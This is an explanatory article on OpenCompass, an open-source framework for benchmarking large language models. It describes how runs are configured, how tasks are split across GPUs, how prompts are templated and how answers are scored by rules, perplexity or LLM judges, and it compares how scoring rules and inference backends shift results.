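# OpenCompass: the open-source toolkit for evaluating large language models

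## What OpenCompass is and what it does

OpenCompass is an open-source Python framework for evaluating large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, develops it. The user chooses one or more models and benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. OpenCompass sends the questions to the models, scores the answers and puts the scores in a table. Its package description lists more than 100 datasets, on subjects from general knowledge and science to programming and safety. OpenCompass can test models that run on the user's own machines and commercial models available over the internet.

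Such a tool is needed because researchers publish benchmarks one at a time, each with its own data format, question wording and scoring code. Scoring MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, requires a program that finds the chosen letter in the model's answer. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, and scoring it means running the code that the model wrote. IFEval gives the model instructions that a short program can check, with a different check for each kind. In *OpenCompass*, the team's own paper on the software, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a broad assessment of one model can take dozens or even hundreds of such benchmarks, and that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the text that the model receives.

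A shared framework can take over most of the repeated work of loading data and scoring answers. It can also record the exact prompt wording in a file that other people can read and rerun, though this doesn't make models less sensitive to wording. A benchmark's name alone doesn't fully identify a test, because OpenCompass often has several configurations for the same raw data, with different prompts, examples or scoring methods.

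### Origins

The OpenCompass code repository dates from 15 June 2023, according to *awesome-llama*, Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source projects. The toolkit builds on two older pieces of software.

The first, OpenICL, came out of the same laboratory a few months earlier. It was built for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *OpenICL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the process among three components. A retriever selects the examples, a prompt template joins them to the test question, and an inferencer passes the resulting text to the model and collects its prediction. Wu, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to let researchers compare methods of in-context learning that had been in separate codebases, and they described the toolkit's usefulness for evaluating models as a side product. Evaluation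 is the purpose of OpenCompass, which reuses some of OpenICL's code and keeps the three components. Its two main kinds of task are still named after OpenICL: `OpenICLInferTask` and `OpenICLEvalTask`.

MMEngine, the other foundation, is a general library for training deep learning models, from the open-source project OpenMMLab. OpenCompass uses its configuration system. Users describe an evaluation in a Python file, which can import ready-made descriptions of models and datasets with MMEngine's `read_base()` function, so few users have to write these descriptions from scratch.

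### The family of names

The name OpenCompass refers to both the evaluation software and the wider platform around it. In January 2024 the team announced "OpenCompass 2.0" and named the platform's parts. OpenCompass' project page from early 2024 describes them. CompassKit is a collection of evaluation toolkits for language models and for models that also take images. CompassHub is a catalogue of benchmarks that accepts submissions from outside the team. CompassRank is a set of leaderboards based on both public and proprietary benchmarks. The software in the repository open-compass/opencompass is one of the toolkits in CompassKit.

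Another, VLMEvalKit, tests vision-language models, which take images or video along with text. When the team announced its release in December 2023, it handled seven benchmarks and a little over 20 models. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024) now count more than 450 model configurations and over 330 benchmarks in *VLMEvalKit*, a paper they have kept up to date. The model being tested always writes out its answer. If a simple match fails to find the chosen option, a second language model can decide which option comes closest. An optional stricter mode for multiple-choice questions presents a question with N options N times, shifting the order of the options each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. On a four-option question, this cuts the chance of success by independent guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. Since August 2026, OpenCompass has been able to load VLMEvalKit's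 datasets and apply its metrics, so one run can cover text and images. Cao and colleagues had listed multimodal evaluation as future work.

AgentCompass tests agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, for example by running commands or searching the web. The team released it in September 2026 with more than 30 benchmarks. An agent's score depends on the model, the harness and the environment. The harness is the program that turns a model into an agent by managing its prompts and tool calls, such as Claude Code or OpenHands. The environment is the machine or sandbox where the agent's commands run. *AgentCompass* (AgentCompass Team, 2026) therefore keeps the benchmark, harness, environment and model separate, so that a user can change one and hold the others fixed. The team's results support this design. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software-repair tasks,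 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 44.0 over three runs with the Mini-SWE-agent harness and 63.0 with OpenHands. A compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-pro fell from 72.4 to 61.8 with the same change. Changing the harness, which many score tables don't mention, therefore reversed the two models' ranking.

### Basic concepts of evaluation

How OpenCompass tests a model depends first on whether it is a base model or a chat model. A base model has been trained only to continue text, using a very large body of writing. A chat model has been trained further, on example answers or human preferences, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given only a question, a base model may continue with another question, since one could plausibly come next, while a chat model will normally try to answer.

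A zero-shot prompt contains only the task and the test question. A few-shot prompt also includes solved examples before the question, which show the model the task and the expected form of the answer. A "5-shot" prompt has five examples. Wu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the choice and order of the examples can change the result considerably.

There are also two main ways to get an answer out of a model. In perplexity-based evaluation, or PPL, the model writes nothing. OpenCompass' *FAQ* describes the procedure for multiple-choice questions: join the question to each of the n options in turn, which gives n texts, and compute the model's perplexity for each. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

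$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The option in the text with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. A cheaper variant compares only the probabilities of the option labels and needs one pass through the model where PPL needs n. OpenCompass rarely uses it, because something as small as a space next to a label can change how the model's software cuts the text into tokens, and with it the result.

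In generation-based evaluation (Gen), the model writes a free-form response, and a program must then extract the answer. OpenCompass generally uses PPL for base models on multiple-choice questions and Gen for everything else. It always uses Gen for chat models because many commercial services don't provide the probabilities that PPL requires. It also uses Gen for base models on multiple-choice questions if the user wants them to write out their reasoning.

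The two methods, PPL and Gen, fail in different ways. An older edition of OpenCompass' *Quick Start* shows sample scores for two small base models, OPT-350M and OPT-125M. On Winograd, where each question has two options, they scored 51.2% and 49.8% with PPL, which is about chance. On SIQA, which has three options, they scored 21.6% and 12.4% with Gen, well below the 33% expected by chance. PPL always returns one of the options, so a model without the relevant ability still scores near chance. With Gen, a model can also lose points by producing text that contains no recognisable option, which is the most likely explanation for the SIQA scores. A low Gen score may therefore reflect poor knowledge, a badly formatted answer or a weak extraction program.

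The next step is scoring, which Cao and colleagues divide by type of task into objective and subjective evaluation. Objective evaluation is for tasks with a definite correct answer, such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The software compares the output with a reference and computes a metric such as accuracy, the share of correct answers. Subjective evaluation is for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A second language model, called an LLM judge, rates the answer on qualities like coherence or compares it with another model's answer. OpenCompass also offers LLM judges for objective questions whose correct answers can take too many forms for a fixed rule to check.

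According to OpenCompass's workflow guide, the model version, the data version, the installed software, random settings and the choice of judge all affect results. Cao and colleagues call objective evaluation fully reproducible, which is fair for a fixed rule applied to saved answers but too strong for a whole run.

### One question through the four stages

An OpenCompass evaluation has four stages: configuration, inference, evaluation and summary. The current edition of OpenCompass' *Quick Start* runs OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 64 questions from GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. A similar problem, such as "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?", would go through the same four stages.

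**Configuration.** The user writes a short Python file, `quick_start_eval.py`, which imports ready-made descriptions of the model and the dataset. The model's description includes its name and the access key for OpenAI's service. The dataset's description specifies which fields hold the question and the reference answer, how to build the prompt and how to score the reply. When the user starts the run, OpenCompass creates a folder named after the date and time and saves a copy of the full configuration in its `configs/` subfolder. A partitioner then divides the work into tasks, and a runner launches them.

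During **inference**, OpenCompass inserts the question into the prompt template. One template in OpenCompass' guide to mathematical evaluation also asks the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, which is mathematical typesetting code that a program can easily find. The model might reply that 12 times 8 is 96 and that 96 minus 70 leaves 26. OpenCompass saves the reply, without yet checking the answer, as JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) in the model's subfolder under `predictions/`.

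**Evaluation.** A GSM8K reference answer is a worked solution followed by four hash marks and the final number, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its GSM8K software. Only the number is scored, so the scoring code extracts it from both the reference and the reply before an evaluator compares them. Here both numbers are 26, so they match. If the model had ended with "twenty-six", a rule that matches only digits could have marked correct arithmetic as wrong. OpenCompass writes the accuracy to another JSON file, under `results/`. By default it also records whether each answer was correct in that file, as OpenCompass' *Task Execution and Monitoring* explains, so users can look for such mistakes.

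**Summary.** The summarizer collects the scores and writes a table to `summary/`, in formats that include CSV (for spreadsheets) and Markdown. Older documentation calls this stage visualization, and the command-line option for running it alone is still `viz`. The baker's question now appears only as part of the dataset's accuracy. Each row gives the dataset, the metric, the mode (`gen` in this case), one score per model and a version code. OpenCompass computes the code from the prompt, the scoring method, the limit on answer length and other settings. OpenCompass' *Results Summary* recommends using it to check whether two results are comparable. The demonstration is a good way to test the installation, but it is a poor test of GPT-6 Astra because, with 64 questions, a single answer moves the accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

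## How a run is configured and executed

### The configuration file

A configuration needs only two lists, `models` and `datasets`. This one compares Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, running on the user's own machine, with GPT-6 Astra on GSM8K:

```python
from mmengine.config import read_base

with read_base():
    from opencompass.configs.models.hf_llama.hf_llama3_8b_instruct import models as llama_models
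    from opencompass.configs.models.openai.gpt_6_astra import models as gpt_models
    from opencompass.configs.datasets.gsm8k.gsm8k_0shot_gen_a58960 import gsm8k_datasets

models = llama_models + gpt_models
datasets = gsm8k_datasets
```

The imports under `read_base()` fetch ready-made entries from the OpenCompass repository. Both model files define a list named `models`, so the example renames each one on import to keep the second from overwriting the first. The plus sign joins the two lists. The file only declares what to run, and the `opencompass` command schedules the work.

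Each entry in a list is a Python dictionary. The Llama entry specifies the Python class that runs the model, a short name for the results and the location of the weights. It also limits each answer to 1,024 tokens, sets the batch size (the number of questions the model processes together) to eight and assigns one GPU, the processor that does the computing.

Users can change these values after the import, but if two variables refer to the same imported list, a change made through one also appears in the other. A user who wants to test a model at two settings could therefore test the same setting twice. OpenCompass's *MMEngine-Based Configuration Syntax* recommends making a deep copy, a fully independent duplicate, before changing anything that another variable also uses.

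A dataset entry has three main parts. `reader_cfg` specifies which fields hold the question and answer, and which portion of the data to use. `infer_cfg` covers the prompt and inference method, and `eval_cfg` covers the scoring.

Four more fields are optional. `infer` and `eval` control how OpenCompass divides and launches the work in those two stages, `summarizer` controls the results table, and `work_dir` sets the output folder. OpenCompass fills in defaults for a local run if the user leaves them out.

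### When the file and the command line disagree

For a quick trial, users can skip the configuration file and specify models and datasets on the command line with `--models` and `--datasets`. If they use both methods, the `models`, `datasets` and `summarizer` fields in the file override the matching options, and OpenCompass doesn't merge them. For example, if a user runs the file above and adds a third model with `--models`, OpenCompass ignores that model.

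The other options differ in whether they override the configuration file. `--work-dir` overrides the output folder set there. `--max-num-workers` (the limit on how many tasks run at once), `--max-workers-per-gpu` and `--retry` have an effect only when there is no configuration file. OpenCompass' FAQ, an older page, advises raising `--max-num-workers` if a run is slow, but a user with a configuration file has to set the number in the file's `infer` field.

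Users can catch both mistakes without running a model. With `--dry-run --config-verbose`, OpenCompass prints the configuration, including the defaults it has filled in, and shows how it would divide the work.

### Connecting to a model

OpenCompass can call commercial models through the vendors' own software development kits, and has classes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, among others. In July 2026 it added support for OpenAI's Responses API, a newer interface to OpenAI's models, and for LiteLLM, a gateway to many vendors' models. These models need no local GPU, and their configuration entries can limit the rate of requests. OpenCompass recommends keeping the access key in an environment variable instead of the configuration file, which makes the file safer to share.

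Many other servers accept requests in OpenAI's format. OpenCompass can use any of them if the model entry gives the server's address, and the server can be on the user's own machine.

For models with downloadable weights, the default inference backend is Hugging Face Transformers, which supports a very wide range of models. OpenCompass' *Accelerate Evaluation Inference with vLLM or LMDeploy* describes two faster backends. vLLM, for example, uses GPU memory more efficiently and adds queued requests to a batch as earlier ones finish, so short answers aren't delayed by the longest one. Adding `-a vllm` or `-a lmdeploy` to the command switches Hugging Face entries to that backend if it supports the model. The user can also start either backend as a server and connect to it as an OpenAI-compatible endpoint. The server then loads the weights once for all tasks.

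Installing both backends in one Python environment may break the one installed first. They may need different versions of PyTorch, the library underneath most language models, or of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its GPUs, and an environment can hold only one version of a package. OpenCompass' *Installation and Environment Setup* recommends a separate environment for each backend. LMDeploy's *Model Evaluation Guide* also recommends keeping LMDeploy separate from OpenCompass itself. In its example, one server runs the model under test and another runs CompassVerifier-32B, an LLM judge, so the evaluation software only has to send requests to them.

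Some code benchmarks need another environment, with Python 3.10. OpenCompass recommends Python 3.12 for general use, but APPS, TACO and the code-generation part of LiveCodeBench depend on pyext 0.7, an old package that uses `inspect.getargspec`, a function Python 3.11 removed. On Python 3.11 and later, the installer skips pyext and OpenCompass installs normally, so a user may not notice the problem until one of these benchmarks fails to run.

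### From pairs to tasks

After reading the configuration, OpenCompass pairs every model with every dataset. Inference and scoring each have their own partitioner, which turns the pairs into tasks, and their own runner, which executes them. A user can, for example, run inference on a cluster and score the answers on one machine.

The simplest partitioner, `NaivePartitioner`, makes one task per pair, which gives six tasks in this example. If one dataset is much larger than the others, most of the GPUs may sit idle while one works through it. `SizePartitioner` tries to avoid this by splitting large datasets and merging small ones. According to *Efficient Evaluation*, an older OpenCompass guide, it estimates a dataset's workload as the number of questions times a coefficient, and keeps each task's workload below a maximum. In the guide's listing, generation-based evaluation (Gen) has a coefficient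 of 20 and a maximum of 2,000.

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. A task can hold at most 2,000 / 20 = 100 of them, so the number of tasks is

$$\left\lceil \frac{1319}{100} \right\rceil = 14$$

The partitioner is designed to make tasks of equal size, which would put about 94 questions in each. If the other two datasets have 40 and 30 questions, their weighted sizes are 800 and 600, so both fit into one task. Each model then has 15 inference tasks, and the whole run has 30, compared with six under `NaivePartitioner`.

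With perplexity-based evaluation (PPL), the coefficient is the number of candidate answers, since the model has to process each one. A task could then hold 500 four-option questions.

The same guide contradicts this calculation in another example. It sets the maximum task size to 5,000 and describes the resulting tasks as 5,000 samples each, although a coefficient of 20 would allow only 250. The calculation with the coefficient is more likely to be right, because the FAQ also describes the size limit as proportional to the number of entries but not equal to it. (Anyone copying the example should also know that it uses `LocalRunner` without importing it, so it won't run as printed.)

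The guide calls this way of estimating computation "rather crude". The estimate ignores answer length, so a question that leads a model to write thousands of words of reasoning counts the same as one it answers in a sentence. This weakness probably matters more now than when the team wrote the guide.

A run started from the command line without a configuration file uses `NumWorkerPartitioner`, which divides the work according to the number of workers, instead of `SizePartitioner`. The `--max-num-workers` option then sets both this partitioner's main setting and the number of tasks that can run at once. The 14-task split applies only if the configuration selects `SizePartitioner` with the values above. `SizePartitioner` is unsuitable for scoring, and the guide's example uses `NaivePartitioner` for that step.

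### Runners and tasks

`LocalRunner` launches tasks as processes on the user's machine. `SlurmRunner` submits them to Slurm, a program that divides a computing cluster among its users, and `DLCRunner` submits them to Alibaba's cloud service for deep learning. The team's paper, *OpenCompass*, also lists Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service. The runner translates each task into a command for the system it uses, tracks the task's progress and restarts it if it fails, up to a retry limit that the user can set.

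The number of tasks that run at once depends partly on the model's size. If a model needs four GPUs and the machine has eight, `LocalRunner` runs two tasks and the others wait. Several copies of a small model can share one GPU. On Slurm or Alibaba's service, OpenCompass cannot directly check which GPUs are available, so a user who wants to occupy at most eight for the same model has to limit the run to two tasks manually.

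Each task is a standalone script that reads its own configuration. Because tasks within a stage don't depend on one another, they can run on different machines and in any order. OpenCompass downloads some datasets and models from the internet on first use, so anyone using an offline cluster has to copy the cached files to it beforehand.

### Scoring during inference

With the older task types, `OpenICLInferTask` and `OpenICLEvalTask`, inference and evaluation run in series, and OpenCompass can start scoring a dataset only after the model has answered all its questions. An update announced on 20 March 2026 lets OpenCompass run inference for several tasks concurrently while an evaluation watcher looks for finished tasks and starts scoring them. The update also added heartbeats, regular signals that show whether a process is still running. OpenCompass' workflow guide lists the new task types,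 `OpenICLInferConcurrentTask` and `OpenICLEvalWatchTask`, and points to a tutorial that uses both with a commercial model.

The team's paper appeared two months later, in May 2026, and still describes the whole workflow as serial. As future work, it proposes scoring one dataset while the model answers questions from another, which is almost exactly what the March announcement describes. This passage was probably already out of date, since the paper covers only the two older task types. The feature exists, but a user who writes an `infer` or `eval` field by hand has to select the new task types there.

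Suppose three datasets are run one at a time, and each takes 20 minutes of inference and 5 minutes of scoring. The run takes 75 minutes if inference and scoring happen in series. It takes 65 if they overlap, because only the last dataset's scoring has to wait until inference is over. The time saved cannot exceed the total scoring time, so it is tiny for GSM8K, where scoring means comparing two numbers, and larger for benchmarks that need an LLM judge or execute code. The saving also shrinks if the judge and the tested model need the same GPUs.

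### Resuming a run

OpenCompass saves the output of every stage, so an interrupted run doesn't have to start over. With `--reuse` and the timestamp of an earlier run, it returns to that run's folder and skips the finished tasks. If a machine working through the 14 GSM8K tasks in order fails during the tenth, the first nine don't have to be rerun. If `--reuse` is given without a timestamp, OpenCompass picks the newest run in the output folder, which could belong to a different experiment if several share the default folder. Following the workflow guide's advice to give each experiment its own folder avoids this.

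The `--mode` option lets the user run just one stage (`infer`, `eval` or `viz`). For example, if the rule that extracts answers has a bug, the user can fix it and score the saved responses again without paying a vendor for new ones.

Reusing earlier results is riskier after a change to the prompt or the model's settings. Finished tasks would keep their old answers while the remaining tasks used the new settings, so one score could mix the two. Starting a new run is safer. The `configs/` folder keeps the configuration of every run that has written to that output folder, so users can check later whether the settings changed.

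### How much time parallel execution saves

According to the team's paper, dividing an evaluation into parallel tasks drastically shortens it, but the paper reports no timing experiment to support this. OpenCompass does publish timings for different inference backends in its guide to vLLM and LMDeploy. In a test of Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K with one Nvidia A800 GPU, inference took 24 minutes 26 seconds with Hugging Face, 11 minutes 15 seconds with LMDeploy (2.2 times as fast) and 7 minutes 52 seconds with vLLM (3.1 times as fast). Accuracy varied by up to 1.6 percentage points between backends.

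This is a substantial gain, but it was measured with one small model on one dataset. The Hugging Face configuration in the guide processes eight questions at a time, and a larger batch might have narrowed the gap. The test also used only one GPU, so it doesn't measure the effect of spreading tasks across a cluster.

Splitting the work can even make a run slower, because each task that runs a local model has to load the weights again. In a GitHub discussion, *Loading the same model multiple times in opencompass for evaluation*, a user who had divided MMLU into 40 tasks observed that loading took about as long as inference. A respondent explained that the task system was designed for clusters such as Slurm and could slow down a run on a single machine, and suggested larger tasks or `NaivePartitioner`.

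A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let L be the time to load the model, I the total inference time, k the number of equal tasks and w the number of workers, each with enough GPUs for one task. The run then takes

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{k}{w} \right\rceil \left( L + \frac{I}{k} \right)$$

Suppose loading takes 1 minute and inference takes 40 minutes in total. With 40 tasks, each task spends as long on loading as on inference, as the user seems to have found.

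| Tasks | Workers | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41 minutes |
| 40 | 1 | 80 minutes |
| 40 | 8 | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 8 | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 40 | 2 minutes |

On one worker, splitting the job into 40 tasks nearly doubles the time. With 40 workers, the same split makes the run about 20 times as fast as a single task. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they make the paper's claim plausible for a large cluster. With eight workers, eight tasks finish sooner than 40, which suggests using one task per worker. However, real tasks are rarely equal, and if one of the eight contains unusually long answers, the other seven workers will finish early and wait. Somewhat smaller tasks may then be worth the extra loading.

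## How prompts are built and answers scored

### Dataset templates and meta templates

OpenCompass builds each prompt in two steps. First, the dataset's prompt template turns a question into text or messages. Then the model's meta template adapts them to the model, so one dataset file can be used with many models. Task instructions, such as a request to put the final answer in a box, belong in the dataset template. OpenCompass's *Model-side Conversation Template Protocol* reserves the meta template for content that a model should receive in every evaluation.

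Dataset templates come in two versions. The older one, `PromptTemplate`, labels each piece of text with one of OpenCompass' own roles: SYSTEM for general instructions, HUMAN for the person asking and BOT for the model. OpenAI's message format uses the names `system`, `user` and `assistant`, so the meta template has to map one set of names to the other. `RawPromptTemplate`, which the team added in March 2026, uses OpenAI's names from the start and needs no mapping, as OpenCompass' *Building Input Messages with RawPromptTemplate* explains. The baker problem looks like this in each version:

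| Text | Role in `PromptTemplate` | Role after mapping | Role in `RawPromptTemplate` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the following problem. | SYSTEM | `system` | `system` |
| A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left? | HUMAN | `user` | `user` |
| Answer: | BOT | none (OpenCompass drops the text) | no entry needed |

If the mapping is right, the model receives the same two messages either way. Without a meta template, the older version loses its roles, and OpenCompass normally joins the texts into one string. If the meta template doesn't define SYSTEM, the instruction can fall back to the HUMAN role. Two models tested with the same dataset file may then get the instruction in different places.

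OpenCompass drops the final BOT text in generation-based evaluation (Gen) because commercial services generally don't let the caller write the beginning of the model's reply. It does the same for local models to keep the comparison consistent, so the word "Answer:" in the template has no effect on a Gen score. In perplexity-based evaluation (PPL), OpenCompass keeps this text because it contains the option to be scored.

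Even with `RawPromptTemplate`, a meta template can still add text to the dataset's prompt. If the model-side message has the same role as the dataset message in the corresponding position, OpenCompass puts the model-side text in front. If no later dataset message has that role, it inserts a new message. A user who adds "Answer concisely" to only one of two models therefore gives them slightly different tests. The results table is unlikely to show this, since all the models in a dataset's row share one version code.

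### Hidden answers and doubled markers

Each sample in a dataset contains both the question and the reference answer, so a careless template could include the answer in the prompt. OpenCompass guards against this by blanking the field that the dataset's `reader_cfg` lists as `output_column`. If a template ends in `Answer: {answer}`, the prompt ends after the colon. The solved examples in a few-shot prompt need visible answers and have their own template, `ice_template`. OpenCompass inserts the formatted examples at a placeholder in the main prompt.

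OpenCompass masks only the field in `output_column`. If another field holds a worked solution and the template includes it, the prompt will contain the answer. OpenCompass also leaves misspelled field names in the prompt, braces included, so a template with `{qestion}` would send the model that literal text instead of the question. OpenCompass's *Prompt Template* recommends checking finished prompts with the Prompt Viewer tool, which should expose both mistakes.

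Chat models are trained on text with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, usually comes with a chat template that adds these markers. An older-style meta template can also add them for local models that accept plain strings. If a user applies both templates, the model receives two sets of markers, a format that was probably not in its training data.

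OpenCompass warns against this but gives no measurements. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the effect of a much smaller duplication in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They applied the chat template themselves, and Ollama, a program for running models locally, added another start-of-text token in front. Removing that token raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.34 percentage points. A full second set of markers could plausibly do more damage. Prompt Viewer wouldn't show an extra token like this, because the backend adds it after OpenCompass has finished the prompt.

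### How PPL chooses an option

A PPL template contains one complete text per option. If S is the total log-probability of a text and N is its number of tokens, the perplexity formula shortens to

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

The lowest perplexity, which decides the answer, is therefore the highest average log-probability per token, S/N. Picking the highest total, S, would also be a reasonable rule, but it can give a different answer. Suppose the question "What is the capital of the United States?" takes 10 tokens with a total log-probability of −20, and there are two options:

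| Option | Tokens in option | Log-probability of option | S | N | S/N | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | −3 | −23 | 11 | −2.09 | 8.1 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4 | −4 | −24 | 14 | −1.71 | 5.6 |

Boston has the higher total log-probability, but Washington has the higher average. The total puts long options at a disadvantage because a log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise it. The average can instead favour options with predictable endings. After "Washington, D." the last token is nearly certain, so it barely lowers the total but still adds to N, which brings the average closer to zero. A wrong option with a predictable ending would also benefit.

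If the texts differ only in a final letter, they normally have the same length, so the two rules agree. In one example from OpenCompass' documentation, three texts end in a letter and a fourth ends in the sentence "None of them is true", so length matters again.

### A 2024 comparison of scoring rules

Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, measured how much the choice of rule can change a score. In July 2024 they published results for Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on four multiple-choice datasets, with zero-shot prompts that they kept the same across methods. Their OpenCompass-style rule compares the probabilities of the option letters. The other three come from the LM Evaluation Harness, a similar tool from the research group EleutherAI, and use the whole answer, letter and text. One takes the total log-probability, and the other two divide it by the number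 of tokens or characters. For Llama2-70B, the accuracies in percent were:

| Rule | HellaSwag | MedQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass-style | 82.3 | 25.1 | 66.5 | 61.2 |
| Total | 64.8 | 50.8 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Per token | 82.8 | 47.1 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Per character | 83.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 | 60.6 |

No rule gives the highest score on all four datasets. Dividing by length raises the score a lot on HellaSwag but lowers it on MedQA and MMLU. Pimentel and colleagues found that on HellaSwag, using the undivided total led Mistral-7B to choose answers that were too short.

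On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same model scored 25.1% with one rule and 50.8% with another. With the OpenCompass-style rule, all four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1%, about what guessing would give with four options. Llama2-70B was clearly better at medical questions than that, so something in this setup, perhaps how the tokenizer handled the letters, probably kept the rule from measuring its ability.

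The table is more reliable than the paper's text, which gives an MMLU range of 61.4% to 65.8% for Mistral-7B. Those figures belong to Llama2-70B, and Mistral-7B's scores run from 52.5% to 61.8%. The text also calls Llama2-70B the best model in every case. However, Mistral-7B beat it on OpenBookQA with the OpenCompass-style rule, 64.6% to 61.2%, so the choice of rule changed which model came first.

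These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and Pimentel and colleagues didn't test Gen, which OpenCompass uses for all chat models. They also included no solved examples in the prompts, although evaluations of base models on MMLU often include five.

### Rules and judges

Before OpenCompass scores a Gen response, a postprocessor removes redundant text from both the response and the reference answer and puts them into a common format. A rule-based evaluator then compares them without calling another model. For multiple-choice questions, it finds the option letter with string matching or regular expressions (search patterns for text). `MathEvaluator` parses LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, to check whether two results agree. *OpenCompass* also lists general metrics such as F1 and older ones such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap in wording.

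`GenericLLMEvaluator` is meant for correct answers that the rules would miss. It puts the question, the reference answer and the response into a prompt and asks an LLM judge to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The code that reads the verdict looks only for these two letters, so OpenCompass' *LLM as Judge Evaluation* warns that prompts asking for "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" won't work.

OpenCompass's own example of a cascade evaluator comes close to this mistake. Its grading prompt contains an instruction to reply with just the letter A or B, and a few lines later another to reply with CORRECT or INCORRECT. Neither word contains an A or a B, so a judge that follows the second instruction gives no readable verdict. Deleting that instruction when copying the example avoids the problem.

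The same prompt instructs the judge to assume the reference answer is right and not to solve the problem itself. This makes the task easier for a judge weak at mathematics, but any error in the dataset's answer key carries over into the score. In subjective evaluation, the reference is the output of a strong closed model, so changing that model can change the score.

Judges also make mistakes. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,566 answers with human-checked verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right about 90% of the time, and the small Qwen3-0.6B only 56%. The test set gave priority to disputed answers, so error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower. The comparison didn't include CompassVerifier-32B, the judge OpenCompass uses for its academic leaderboard.

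### The cascade evaluator

A judge costs more than a rule, so `CascadeEvaluator` can apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to the judge. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. The rules accept 700, the judge sees the other 300 and accepts 60 of them, and the final accuracy is

$$\frac{700 + 60}{1000} = 76\%$$

OpenCompass also prints an accuracy for the judge's part, here 60/300 = 20%. This figure covers only the answers that the rules had rejected, so it isn't an estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

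In parallel mode, the rules and the judge are both applied to all 1,000 answers, and an answer counts as correct if either accepts it. OpenCompass describes this mode as more lenient, but the other mode uses the same criterion, so the same verdicts produce the same score in both. The difference is that parallel mode makes 1,000 calls to the judge instead of 300.

Neither mode can correct the score when the rules accept a wrong answer. Suppose 20 of the 700 accepted answers are wrong, perhaps because a search pattern extracted an option's letter from a sentence rejecting that option. Cascade mode doesn't send these answers to the judge. In parallel mode the judge may reject all 20, but they still count as correct and the score stays at 76%. If the judge agreed with the rules on the other 680, its verdicts alone would have given 74%.

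The cascade can therefore only raise a score. It works well when rules are too strict but doesn't help when they are too generous. Parallel mode at least produces the verdicts a user needs to look for disagreements.

### The same benchmark in two toolkits

Two toolkits can give the same model very different scores on the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Korean company NAVER Cloud, built OmniEvaluator, which runs several evaluation toolkits through one interface. In September 2026 they published a comparison of VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval, another toolkit for models that take images. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 82.2 with lmms-eval and 25.6 with VLMEvalKit.

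The answers were probably about equally good, since a small judge model that the team had trained gave them 84.3 and 84.6. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the toolkits parse answers, but they don't trace it to a particular rule. An error in VLMEvalKit, or in the code that connects it to OmniEvaluator, could also have caused it.

Prompts also had large effects. On POPE, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's lmms-eval score fell from 88.4 to 0.0 when a general instruction replaced the toolkit's own request for a particular answer format. The new answers still scored 87.1 with the judge, so the parser had rejected mostly correct answers. On MMStar, the same change made the answers themselves worse, lowering the lmms-eval score from 62.7 to 47.9 and the judge's score from 61.5 to 48.0.

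This comparison didn't include OpenCompass, whose text evaluators are separate from VLMEvalKit's. But OpenCompass users who import VLMEvalKit's metrics may get scores that aren't comparable with those from lmms-eval.

### How the backend changes a score

The inference backend can also change the answers. Pape and colleagues ran five models on four benchmarks with Hugging Face Transformers and five other backends, including vLLM and LMDeploy. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% with Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama.

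Much of this came from settings that a user can correct. By default, Ollama penalises repeated words, which hurts step-by-step reasoning, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. LMDeploy, which had also added a start-of-text token, scored 73.54% with the same model. Removing that token raised its score by 4.70 points, almost level with Transformers.

Other differences have no simple fix. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after it. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Qwen3 30B scored 45.45% with Transformers, 40.40% with LMDeploy and about 40.15% with vLLM, the three local backends that OpenCompass supports. The gap between Transformers and the other two is about ten questions.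 Transformers had no consistent advantage across the other models and benchmarks.

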